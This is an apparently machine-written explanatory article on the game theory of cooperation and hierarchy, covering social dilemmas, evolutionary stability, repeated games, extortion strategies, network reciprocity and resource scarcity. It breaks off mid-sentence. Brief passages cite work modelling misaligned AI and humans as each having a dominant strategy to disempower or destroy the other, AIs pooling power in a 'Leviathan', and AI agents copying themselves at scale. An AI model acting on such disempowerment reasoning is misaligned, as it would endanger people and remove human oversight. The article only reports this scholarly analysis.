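# When cooperation and hierarchy are stable among intelligent agents with limited resources

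## The claim and the game theory it rests on

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Biologists, economists and political scientists use it to ask why self-interested agents help one another, and why their groups often end up with leaders, rules and ranks. An agent is anything that chooses among actions and does better or worse as a result, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Some writers argue from this work that intelligent agents competing for limited resources will settle into cooperation and hierarchy, because such arrangements are stable.

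The prediction has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that intelligent agents with limited resources will come to cooperate in layered organisations from almost any starting point. The weak form is that such an organisation, once it exists, can last because no member gains by breaking away. The weak form doesn't imply the strong one. For example, a country may have a constitution that nobody has reason to overturn, but that doesn't mean every country was bound to arrive at the same one.

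Most of the theorems concern the weak form. A typical proof starts from an arrangement already in place and checks whether anyone would gain by departing from it. Proving that agents reach that arrangement from an arbitrary starting point is harder.

Stewart (2019) comes closest to the strong form of the claim. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* argues that evolution trends towards cooperative organisations of growing scale and "hierarchical depth", though Stewart does not expect selection alone to carry the trend further. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) disputes that AI systems built by today's methods will become cooperative as they become more capable.

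### Two social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a promise. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is in the left column.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
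|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

These numbers can arise when each player starts with 1 unit and can give it up so that the other receives 2. If both give, each ends with 2, and if neither gives, each keeps 1. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player has 3.

Defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0), so game theorists call it the dominant choice. Two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) requires, in addition to the usual ordering of the payoffs, that mutual cooperation yield more than the average of exploiting and being exploited. Here that average is 1.5, below 2, so players who meet many times can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other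 than by cooperating every time.

The players can be whole groups. *AI rights for human safety*, a law article, models humans and misaligned artificial general intelligence as the two sides of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even though both would lose a great deal in the conflict. This case is unusually hard because permanently removing the other player also removes any later round in which the victim could retaliate. The article proposes changing the payoffs by giving AIs certain legal rights.

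The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of $n$ players has 1 unit and may put it into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of $r$, and all $n$ players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. A player who contributes therefore gets back $r/n$ from their own unit. If $r$ is between 1 and $n$, each contribution increases the group's total but leaves the contributor worse off.

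In a game with four players, each starts with 1 and can contribute it to a pot that is doubled and split equally. If everyone contributes, each ends with 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. If three contribute, the pot grows from 3 to 6, so the contributors end with 1.5 each and the fourth player ends with 2.5. The fourth player is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' contributions without contributing. Unlike in a two-player game, a contributor who responds by withholding their own contribution takes as much from each of the other contributors as from the free rider.

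### What an equilibrium is

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. A player who switches to cooperation alone reduces their payoff from 1 to 0, even though both players would do better if they switched together. An equilibrium therefore need not be good for any of the players. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, and many games have several.

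The definition of Nash equilibrium rules out changes of strategy that would raise a player's payoff, but allows changes that would leave it the same. In the encyclopedia's example, two players get 2 each if they both choose the first strategy, and 1 each otherwise. A population in which everyone plays the second strategy is in Nash equilibrium. But a newcomer who plays the first strategy also gets 1, so is at no disadvantage, and when two such newcomers meet, they get 2 each and start to spread.

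The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price closed the loophole in 1973 with the evolutionarily stable strategy: one that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. Write $\pi(a \mid b)$ for the payoff to strategy $a$ when it meets strategy $b$. A strategy $s$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative $m$, one of these conditions holds:

- $\pi(s \mid s) > \pi(m \mid s)$, so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
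- $\pi(s \mid s) = \pi(m \mid s)$ and $\pi(s \mid m) > \pi(m \mid m)$, so that the newcomer ties against residents but does worse than they do when it meets its own kind.

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies under the first condition, because against a defector, another defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0. Cooperation fails both conditions, because a defector among cooperators gets 3 while the cooperators get 2. Every evolutionarily stable strategy corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, but the reverse is false. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

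### Cooperators in the one-shot game

Both definitions are static tests of a population's state, so they don't describe how the population changes over time. Evolutionary game theorists most often model that change with the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

Suppose a large population in which agents meet at random and play the dilemma once. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $x$ and gets 2, and otherwise gets 0, so cooperators average $2x$. Defectors average $3x + (1 - x)$, which is $1 + 2x$. The average over everybody works out at $1 + x$. Cooperators fall short of that by $1 - x$, and the replicator equation is

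$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,[\,2x - (1 + x)\,] = -x(1 - x).$$

The right-hand side is negative for every mixture of the two types, so the cooperators' share always falls. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99% cooperators is down to half after 4.6 units and to 1% after 9.2. The better-paid strategy spreads at every moment, yet the average payoff falls steadily from nearly 2 towards 1. The encyclopedia's version of the equation also divides by the average payoff, which slows the decline by at most half and doesn't change its direction.

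The one exception is a population in which everyone cooperates ($x = 1$). It stays that way until a single defector appears, because the replicator dynamics only change the shares of strategies that somebody already plays.

Imitation can produce the replicator dynamics without genes. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this happens when each agent now and then compares its last payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Other ways of learning produce other dynamics, which can differ in odd ways when a game has more than two strategies. Under the Smith dynamic, for example, agents switch only to strategies with a higher current payoff than their own. Even so, in a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that always does slightly worse than paper, some populations end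 up in cycles in which a fair number of agents keep playing the fourth strategy. With only two strategies, any rule that moves agents towards the one with the higher payoff leads to the same outcome as the replicator equation.

The result depends on the assumptions that agents meet at random and only once, that they know nothing of each other's past, that nobody can punish, and that the payoffs never change. The mechanisms that can sustain cooperation work by breaking at least one of these assumptions.

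### Three meanings of "stable"

"Cooperation is stable" can mean that a cooperative equilibrium exists, that a population already at that equilibrium resists invasion, or that a population starting somewhere else would reach it. The weak claim requires the first two, and the strong claim requires all three. A small change to the dilemma can make the third false while the first two remain true.

Suppose some outside authority takes 2 units from anyone who defects on a cooperator, so that exploiting now pays 1 instead of 3. Everyone cooperating is then a Nash equilibrium, since a lone defector drops from 2 to 1. It is evolutionarily stable for the same reason. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium and still evolutionarily stable, since a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 where they get 1. Cooperators now average $2x$ and defectors average 1, and the replicator equation becomes

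$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - x)(2x - 1).$$

Cooperation spreads to the whole population if more than half cooperate at the start and dies out if less than half do. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system moves to that equilibrium, and here each basin covers half the possible starting points. The weak claim is true of this game, but the strong claim is false.

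A heavier fine lowers the threshold. For a fine $f$ greater than 1, the threshold is $1/f$, so a fine of 4 puts it at a quarter. No finite fine of this kind lowers it to zero, because the fine falls only on those who exploit a cooperator, and where there are no cooperators nobody is fined. An authority that fined every defection more than 1 would make cooperation dominant and remove the bad equilibrium, but someone would have to spend resources monitoring and fining a whole population of defectors.

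Multiple equilibria like these are normal. Trivedi and colleagues note that the same agents with the same incentives can usually settle into many stable arrangements, some much better than others, and that small differences may decide which one they reach. The folk theorem, the central result on repeated games, likewise establishes that cooperative equilibria exist among patient players, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

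Resistance to invasion, by definition, covers only rare newcomers. In the game with a fine of 2, cooperators can recover from any influx of defectors that stays below half the population, but if the influx is larger, defectors take over. Animals with a new trait nearly always start out rare, but software agents may not. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that AI agents can already split into copies of themselves, and a large batch of copies can arrive at once.

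### Three forms of hierarchy

None of the games so far includes a hierarchy. Hierarchy here means unequal and ordered influence over decisions, enforcement or the division of work.

In a hierarchy over decisions, some members' choices determine what the others do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a common reason for such hierarchies: people can share only a limited amount of information with one another, so human organisations often have to process information and make decisions through many layers. It also suggests that AI collectives might be able to use more centralised planning, which would mean fewer layers and possibly more inequality between those at the top and the rest.

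In a hierarchy over enforcement, some members hold the power to reward and punish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans (2023)* predicts that many AIs pursuing their own goals would by default produce an "anarchic free-for-all", and proposes that cooperating AIs pool their power in a "Leviathan", an institution that protects its members against defectors. It models the Leviathan on what anthropologists call a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the many band together to restrain would-be bullies. There can be little hierarchy among the enforcers in such a group.

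In a hierarchy over the division of work, some members split up a job, hand out the parts and combine the results. Evans and colleagues describe an AI agent that does this with copies of itself. Each copy may call up another group if its own part proves too hard.

Firms tend to combine all three, so they are easy to confuse. Open-source software projects often don't combine them. The maintainer decides which changes go in, but volunteers choose their own tasks, and the most the maintainer can do to punish a contributor is reject their work. An argument that layers of hierarchy speed up decisions would explain the maintainer's position, but it would not show whether the project needs someone with the power to impose harsher punishments.

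Biologists also use "hierarchical" to mean nested. Turney (2021), in *Major Cooperative Transitions and Management Theory in the Game of Life*, describes a trend in which entities at one level cooperate to form a new entity at a higher level, as cells did when they formed bodies. Nesting doesn't by itself rank any part above another. For example, a league is made up of clubs, but the clubs can all vote as equals. Cooperation doesn't guarantee nesting either. West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, stress that not all cooperative groups are on their way to becoming a higher-level organism.

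Evidence for cooperation does not by itself support hierarchy. The two players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same moves and payoffs, so even if they cooperated forever, neither would be in charge. To produce hierarchy in a model, the modeller must assume either that the agents differ or that an unequal arrangement reduces the resources needed for deciding, punishing or passing on information.

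## Repetition, reputation and who meets whom

In the one-shot dilemma, a defector never meets the victim again. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did before. Biologists call cooperation sustained in this way "direct reciprocity".

### How much future cooperation needs

A player's payoff is $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for exploiting a cooperator and $S$ for being exploited. In the earlier table these are 2, 1, 3 and 0. After each round the players meet again with continuation probability $\delta$, so they play $1/(1-\delta)$ rounds on average.

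The simplest strategy that punishes defection is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Two players who both use it get $R$ in every round, which adds up to $R/(1-\delta)$. If one of them defects, that player gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \;\geq\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

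With the payoffs in the table, the threshold for $\delta$ is $(3-2)/(3-1) = 1/2$, so an expected two rounds are enough. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would be 0.6.

The players must also not know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final round, so both defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. García and van Veelen (2018) point out an exception in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players too simple to count to the last round can't reason this way, so strategies other than always defecting may also be equilibria among them.

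### The folk theorem

The grim trigger can enforce many arrangements besides full cooperation. Game theorists knew this for years before anyone published a proof, so they call the result the folk theorem. The economist James Friedman proved a version in 1971, and Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published a more general one in 1986. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the theorem implies that any pair of average payoffs the game can produce is an equilibrium outcome if $\delta$ is high enough and each player gets more than they would from mutual defection.

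Suppose Ann cooperates in every round, while Bob cooperates in three rounds out of every five and defects in the other two. Ann averages 1.2 per round and Bob 2.4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever after, which gives Ann 1 per round. So if she is patient, she keeps to the pattern, even though Bob's gain over mutual defection is seven times hers. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that in most of the theorem's equilibria one player does better than the other. Permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium, whatever $\delta$ is.

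So the theorem supports the weak claim but gives no reason to expect cooperation over the alternatives. Bob's larger share also gives him no authority over Ann.

### Tit for tat

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament, in which every program played every other for 200 rounds. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament, whose entrants knew the result of the first. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won on total points because many of its opponents ended up cooperating with it.

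Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded that tit for tat was evolutionarily stable. Later work weakened both the tournament result and the stability claim. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoffs Axelrod had chosen.

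Tit for tat does not meet the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy. To meet it, tit for tat would have to score higher than any newcomer against tit-for-tat players or, if they tie there, against other newcomers. A newcomer who always cooperates ties in both cases, because every pairing of the two strategies gives each player 2 per round. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that every strategy without randomisation also fails to meet this definition.

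A third strategy can break the tie in the newcomer's favor. "Suspicious" tit for tat defects first, then copies the other player's previous move. When it meets ordinary tit for tat, the two take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 per round. A newcomer that retaliates only after two defections in a row is exploited in the first round but gets 2 in every later round. If a few players use the suspicious strategy, the more tolerant newcomer therefore spreads at tit for tat's expense.

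### How defectors get back in

A tie in payoffs matters because chance alone can make a harmless newcomer common, and the newcomer can then let in a strategy that the original residents would have kept out. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. In a population of tit-for-tat players with $\delta = 3/4$, a lone defector gets 3 in the first round of each match and 1 after that, for an average of 1.5 per round, which is less than the residents' 2. But if unconditional cooperators have drifted up to a share $y$ of the population, the defector averages 3 against them and $1.5 + 1.5y$ overall. Once $y$ passes one third, the defector averages more than either resident strategy.

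*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2015 paper, suggests that tit for tat may take more effort than unconditional cooperation, since the player has to watch and remember. Any extra effort would give unconditional cooperators a small advantage while defectors are absent, so selection as well as drift could help them spread.

Defection can also collapse. Suspicious tit for tat does as well as the defectors in a population of defectors, so it too can drift in. Once it is common enough, it can be invaded by a player who cooperates twice before starting to copy its partner, because the two can settle into lasting cooperation. García and van Veelen simulated populations of 512 and 1,024 players whose strategies could grow to any complexity, and the populations kept cycling between cooperation and defection. They argue that more sophisticated players wouldn't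 escape the cycle, because for every equilibrium strategy some sequence of newcomers leads away from it.

### Mistakes

Tit for tat also does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake. That second mistake is as likely to lead them into mutual defection as back to cooperation. Over a very long match the pair averages 1.5, however rare the mistakes are, which is no better than if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

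More forgiving strategies recover from mistakes. Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and changes it after 0 or 1. After a single mistake, two players using it both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports the strategy's success in evolutionary simulations with random strategies and mutation. But against a permanent defector, the strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 3 and 1 in turn. The defector averages at least the 2 that residents get from each other, so with these payoffs selection doesn't keep defectors out.

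Mistakes can also create the stability that Boyd and Lorberbaum ruled out. Without mistakes, two strategies may differ only in how they would respond to events that never happen, so selection favors neither. With mistakes, every sequence of moves happens sometimes. Boyd proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Both a modified tit for tat and permanent defection meet this condition.

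### Cooperation without a stable strategy

A population can cooperate nearly all the time even if no single strategy in it lasts. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations that started with random strategies. In each generation, every player either compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen other player, and was more likely to copy the strategy with the higher payoff, or switched to a new strategy at random. With 100 players, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players, and 1% of them switching at random in each generation, the average payoff reached the maximum possible in every version tested.

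In populations of 1,000 and 10,000, cooperation stayed high even when the giver lost up to 0.997 for every 1 the other player received. Cooperation usually broke down because reciprocators drifted into being too lenient, as in the indirect invasions above. In a large population, constant experimentation maintained a varied mix of reciprocators, which slowed this drift. It also shortened periods of defection by supplying the reciprocators that could end them.

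For pairs, this is unusually good evidence for the strong claim, because the simulations began far from cooperation. But the result depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak drew many of them from near the extremes, where players almost always or almost never cooperate after a given outcome, and found that drawing them evenly made the process much less efficient. Too much experimentation also overwhelmed selection. In some games where players do best by taking turns, populations of players who remembered only one round got stuck in a stable arrangement with lower payoffs, which players who remembered two rounds avoided.

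### Extortion and generosity

Tit for tat can at best match its opponent's score. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that do better. They belong to a class called zero-determinant strategies, which let one player force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

An extortionate strategy for the game in the table is to cooperate with probability 4/5 if the other player cooperated in the last round, and to defect otherwise. Suppose the other cooperates in a share $q$ of rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in $0.8q$ of them. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so the long-run averages are

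$$\text{extortioner: } 1 + 2q - 0.8q = 1 + 1.2q, \qquad \text{other player: } 1 + 1.6q - q = 1 + 0.6q.$$

The extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always twice the other player's. The other player can refuse to cooperate, but that lowers both players' payoffs. The other player does best by cooperating every time, which gives them 1.6 and the extortioner 2.2.

Extortion works badly in a population because extortioners also meet each other. Each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they end up with 1 each. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion can't be an outcome of evolution within one population, though it can help cooperation get started. It could last between two separate populations, where extortioners never play their own kind. Hilbe and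 colleagues suggest that host species might exploit the organisms living inside them this way.

Generous strategies do the reverse. One such player always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates one time in ten after the other defects. If the other player defects in a share $d$ of rounds, the generous player averages $2 - 1.1d$ and the other averages $2 - 0.8d$. Each defection lowers both players' averages, though it lowers the generous player's more. Two generous players get 2 each.

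Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out when such a strategy can resist replacement in a population of $N$. A strategy passes their test if no single newcomer has more than a $1/N$ chance of taking over, which is the chance for a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference to payoffs. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy passes if a defecting opponent loses at least $(N+1)/(2N-1)$ times as much as the generous player does. In a large population, this threshold is just over half. The example's ratio is $0.8/1.1$, or 0.73, which is enough in any population of four or more. In simulations, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the generous strategies that pass than expected by chance.

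People sometimes resist extortion too. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players, because people held back some cooperation even when this reduced their own earnings. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result from long games in which participants knew they were playing a computer. Participants came to cooperate with extortioners about as often as with generous co-players, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

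Later work sorts strategies into partners and rivals. *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games* defines a partner strategy as a Nash equilibrium that cooperates fully with itself. A rival strategy ensures that its user never gets less than the other player. Generous strategies are partners and extortionate ones are rivals. Murase and Baek note in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) that tit for tat is both only if nobody makes mistakes.

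Population size affects which kind does well. In a population of two, a player's only competitor is their partner, so all that matters is outscoring that partner. In a population of thousands, holding one partner back barely changes a player's standing, and players do better by scoring highly with many partners.

### Why reciprocity weakens in larger groups

All these results concern two-player games, even when the population is large. In a public goods game, players can't retaliate against only the free rider.

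Players can still use a group version of the grim trigger, and contribute only as long as everyone has. With $n$ players and a pot that grows by a factor of $r$, the earlier condition becomes

$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}.$$

When the pot doubles, the minimum patience needed is 1/3 for a group of four and just under 1/2 for a group of 100. Large groups therefore don't need much more patience than small ones, but they have more trouble starting to cooperate and continuing after mistakes.

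Suppose that groups form at random from a population of strict reciprocators and permanent defectors, that the pot doubles, and that each group expects to play ten rounds. Reciprocators lose a little in every group that contains a defector and gain only in groups without one. For a share $x$ of reciprocators, the chance that all of a player's groupmates are reciprocators is $x^{n-1}$, which shrinks fast as $n$ grows. Reciprocators spread only if

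$$x^{\,n-1} > \frac{(1 - r/n)(1-\delta)}{(r-1)\,\delta}.$$

They therefore need to start as 38% of the population if groups have four members, 76% if they have ten and 98% if they have 100. The cooperative equilibrium still exists in the largest groups, but almost no starting point leads to it.

Mistakes make cooperation even harder to sustain in large groups. If each member has a 1% chance per round of failing to contribute by accident, the first accident happens after about 25 rounds on average in a group of four, but after fewer than two in a group of 100. A more tolerant rule, such as contributing as long as most others do, would survive accidents but let a lone free rider go unpunished. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed this problem in 1988 and concluded that reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues,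 2003) likewise reports that, in the models of its day, cooperation among non-relatives was evolutionarily stable only in small groups.

### Reputation, kinship and neighbours

Cooperation can also be advantageous if its benefits reach other cooperators more often than they would if agents met at random. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006) gives a simple inequality for each of several ways this can happen. Each inequality uses a game in which helping costs the giver $c$ and gives the receiver $b$. The last column applies each rule to the case $b = 3.5c$.

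| What cooperation relies on | Condition | What the symbol means | If $b/c = 3.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting again | $b/c > 1/\delta$ | $\delta$: chance of another round | $\delta$ above 0.29 |
| Reputation | $b/c > 1/q$ | $q$: chance of knowing the other's reputation | $q$ above 0.29 |
| Kinship | $b/c > 1/r$ | $r$: genetic relatedness | $r$ above 0.29 |
| Neighbours | $b/c > k$ | $k$: number of neighbours | three neighbours or fewer |

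Nowak's fifth rule is about selection between groups.

**Reputation.** In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) emphasise in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that the same two people need never meet again. Suppose everyone helps unless they know the other to be a defector. Helpers get $b - c$ from an exchange with each other. A lone defector gets $b$ only from those who don't know its record, so it averages $(1-q)b$. Helping does better if $b - c > (1-q)b$, which rearranges to the rule in the table, $b/c > 1/q$.

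The calculation assumes that people can read a reputation correctly. A simple score that goes up with each act of help and down with each refusal is flawed because someone who refuses to help a defector also loses standing. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that a norm without this flaw evolved in their model. Under this norm, helping a good person or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one.

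This norm requires observers to know the recipient's reputation and agree on it. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is bad and Bob thinks he is good. If Ann refuses to help Carl, she will think she behaved well but Bob will think she behaved badly, so they will now disagree about Ann as well as Carl. A shared public record would prevent this, but whoever keeps it gains influence over who receives help. An agent who can return under a new name also escapes the consequences of a bad reputation.

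**Kinship.** Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when $rb > c$. Here $r$ is relatedness, not the growth factor of the public pot. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative reduces the carrier's fitness by $c$, but a share $r$ of the benefit $b$ goes to copies of the same gene. When $b$ is 3.5 times $c$, selection favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling. *Evolution of Cooperation* notes that the rule can explain why worker ants that never reproduce help the queen. If the benefit of helping depends on how many others also help, the modeller needs to know how often each mix of helpers and non-helpers occurs, as well as the average relatedness.

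**Neighbours.** Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, modelled players on a network where each interacts only with its $k$ neighbours. Now and then a random player replaces its strategy with a neighbour's, copying neighbours with higher payoffs more often. Because strategies spread locally, cooperators form clusters. When a cooperator and a defector compete to be copied, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector does. That extra neighbour provides a benefit $b$, while helping all $k$ neighbours costs $ck$, so cooperators have the advantage if $b > ck$.

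The rule assumes a fixed network much larger than $k$, and payoffs that only slightly affect who copies whom. "Favoured" only means that a single cooperator takes over more often than a newcomer whose strategy makes no difference, which can still be very rare in a large population. The rule also depends on the order of events. If the model first picks a player with a high payoff, who then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, because a cooperator competes directly with the neighbours it has just helped.

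### Algorithmic agents in a network

When $k$ is too high for players to cooperate on their own, replacing some of them with bots can make cooperation possible. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) models such a network with a random share of the players replaced by bots that follow a fixed rule. The remaining players still imitate one another but not the bots. Neutral bots give their neighbours nothing. Bots modelled on tit for tat give cooperators the payoff of mutual cooperation and defectors the payoff of mutual defection.

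The paper's main example has 800 positions, each with four neighbours, and a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, just below what the network rule requires. Without bots, the formula gives a long-run cooperator share of 42%. Raising that share above half takes about 5% tit-for-tat bots or 17% neutral ones.

Neutral bots help just by filling places that real neighbours would otherwise occupy. A player has four neighbours, including the one who might copy them. If a share $p$ of the other three are bots, the number of real neighbours falls from 4 to $4 - 3p$. The network rule holds once $p$ reaches one sixth, which brings that number down to 3.5.

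Cooperation peaks when bots make up 40 to 50% of the network. The formula gives a peak of about 78% cooperators with tit-for-tat bots and 56% with neutral ones. A larger share of bots cuts the remaining players off from each other, so cooperators can't cluster and defectors have fewer cooperators to copy. Fu and colleagues also simulated bots controlled by language models, and again found a minimum and a best share of bots.

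These results come from mathematics and simulation, and real people may not imitate one another as the model assumes. Like the network rule, the formulas assume that payoffs matter only slightly. This level of cooperation also depends on someone outside the game to decide how many bots to install and to keep them running, because the bots gain nothing from their rule and would not survive in competition with the other players.

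## How limited resources change the game

In the games so far, the payoffs don't depend on what the agents use up. Limited resources can affect a game in three ways, which people often confuse when they argue about scarcity. Lack of food or space may limit how many agents can exist. The agents may share a stock, such as a fishery, that shrinks with use. Or each agent may have its own budget, such as energy or computing time, that it spends on every action.

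Scarcity can help cooperators only if it changes the payoffs for cooperating and defecting. A cap on population size doesn't help them by itself. Under the replicator dynamics, their share in the one-shot dilemma falls just as fast in a population of a thousand as in one of a million.

### Stealing from the poor

Requejo and Camacho (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations*, built a model in which it does. Agents meet at random, remember nothing and can't recognise one another. Each holds a store of some resource, which the environment supplies at a constant total rate to agents picked at random. An agent splits in two when its store reaches $E_s$, and agents die at random. A defector spends $E_c$ to take up to $E_r$ from whomever it meets, while cooperators simply don't steal. If everyone has plenty, this is a prisoner's dilemma:

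| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $0$ | $-E_r$ |
| **Defect** | $E_r - E_c$ | $-E_c$ |

The payoffs change because a defector can't take more than its victim has. As defectors spread, cooperators get poorer, and the average amount stolen falls until it equals $E_c$, the amount a defector spends on stealing. The mixture is stable at this point because more defectors would make stealing a net loss, while fewer would let victims recover and make it a net gain. If the average amount stolen is below $E_c$ even when defectors are rare, cooperators take over.

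Suppose agents split at 1,000 units, and a theft costs 300 and takes up to 600. If defectors are rare and cooperators' stores are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000, then 60% of cooperators hold less than 600 and lose 300 on average. The other 40% lose the full 600, so the average haul is 420. Requejo and Camacho assume that the haul shrinks in proportion to the cooperators' share $\rho$, which gives

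$$\rho = \frac{E_c}{E_r - E_r^2/(2E_s)} = \frac{300}{420} \approx 0.71.$$

This is a rough estimate, but their simulations showed the same overall pattern. The simulations also reached the same final mix from any starting mix, which is the kind of result needed to support the strong claim.

However, cooperation here only means not stealing, and the defectors attack without knowing how much their victims have stored. A defector that could check this without using resources would skip victims with little and gain from every theft, so the balance would disappear. The mechanism is therefore less reliable for intelligent agents than for microbes.

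A poorer environment does not necessarily help either. Halving the supply in this model halves the population and leaves the mix unchanged. *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (Requejo and Camacho, 2012) reports the same result for a simpler version, where each agent holds one unit or none and a defector loses its own unit with probability $q$ in each attack. The outcome there depended on $q$ and on what agents needed the resource for. If they needed it only to reproduce, cooperators could at best coexist with defectors. If they also died when they ran out, cooperators took over when $q$ was above 0.72, and defectors took over when it was below 0.62.

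Scarcity changes the mix of cooperators and defectors if something else, such as space, fixes the population size, because each agent then gets less. In *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo and Camacho, 2013), only defectors survive when resources are abundant. Cooperators survive when the supply is below a threshold, though they never take over. Defectors need a unit of resource to attack, and they also rob one another, so few of them can attack when resources are scarce. At the threshold for $q = 0.5$, a defector able to attack does so about 7.6 times in the time it takes the environment to give each agent one unit.

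Requejo and Camacho point to experiments in which cooperative strains of yeast and bacteria survived on little glucose. But *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) proved that cheating can ruin a population that depends on a limited supply of nutrient. In its model, cooperators use part of their intake to make an enzyme that everyone needs to digest the nutrient. Cheaters use the enzyme without making it, so they always grow faster. As the cooperators disappear, so does the enzyme. Food is limited in both models, but only Requejo and Camacho's defectors spend resources on attacks that yield nothing.

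### A shared stock

A shared stock links the agents' payoffs to what the whole population has done before. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, describe the stock by a number $n$ between 0 (depleted) and 1 (full). Cooperators restore it $\theta$ times as fast as defectors deplete it, so if $x$ is the share of cooperators,

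$$\frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)\,[\,\theta x - (1-x)\,].$$

The payoffs shift gradually with $n$. When the stock is full, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest case, depletion swaps the two rows of the payoff table, so that cooperating becomes the dominant choice. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 used earlier, cooperators then earn 1 less than defectors when the stock is full, 1 more when it is depleted, and the same when it is half full. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, the replicator equation becomes

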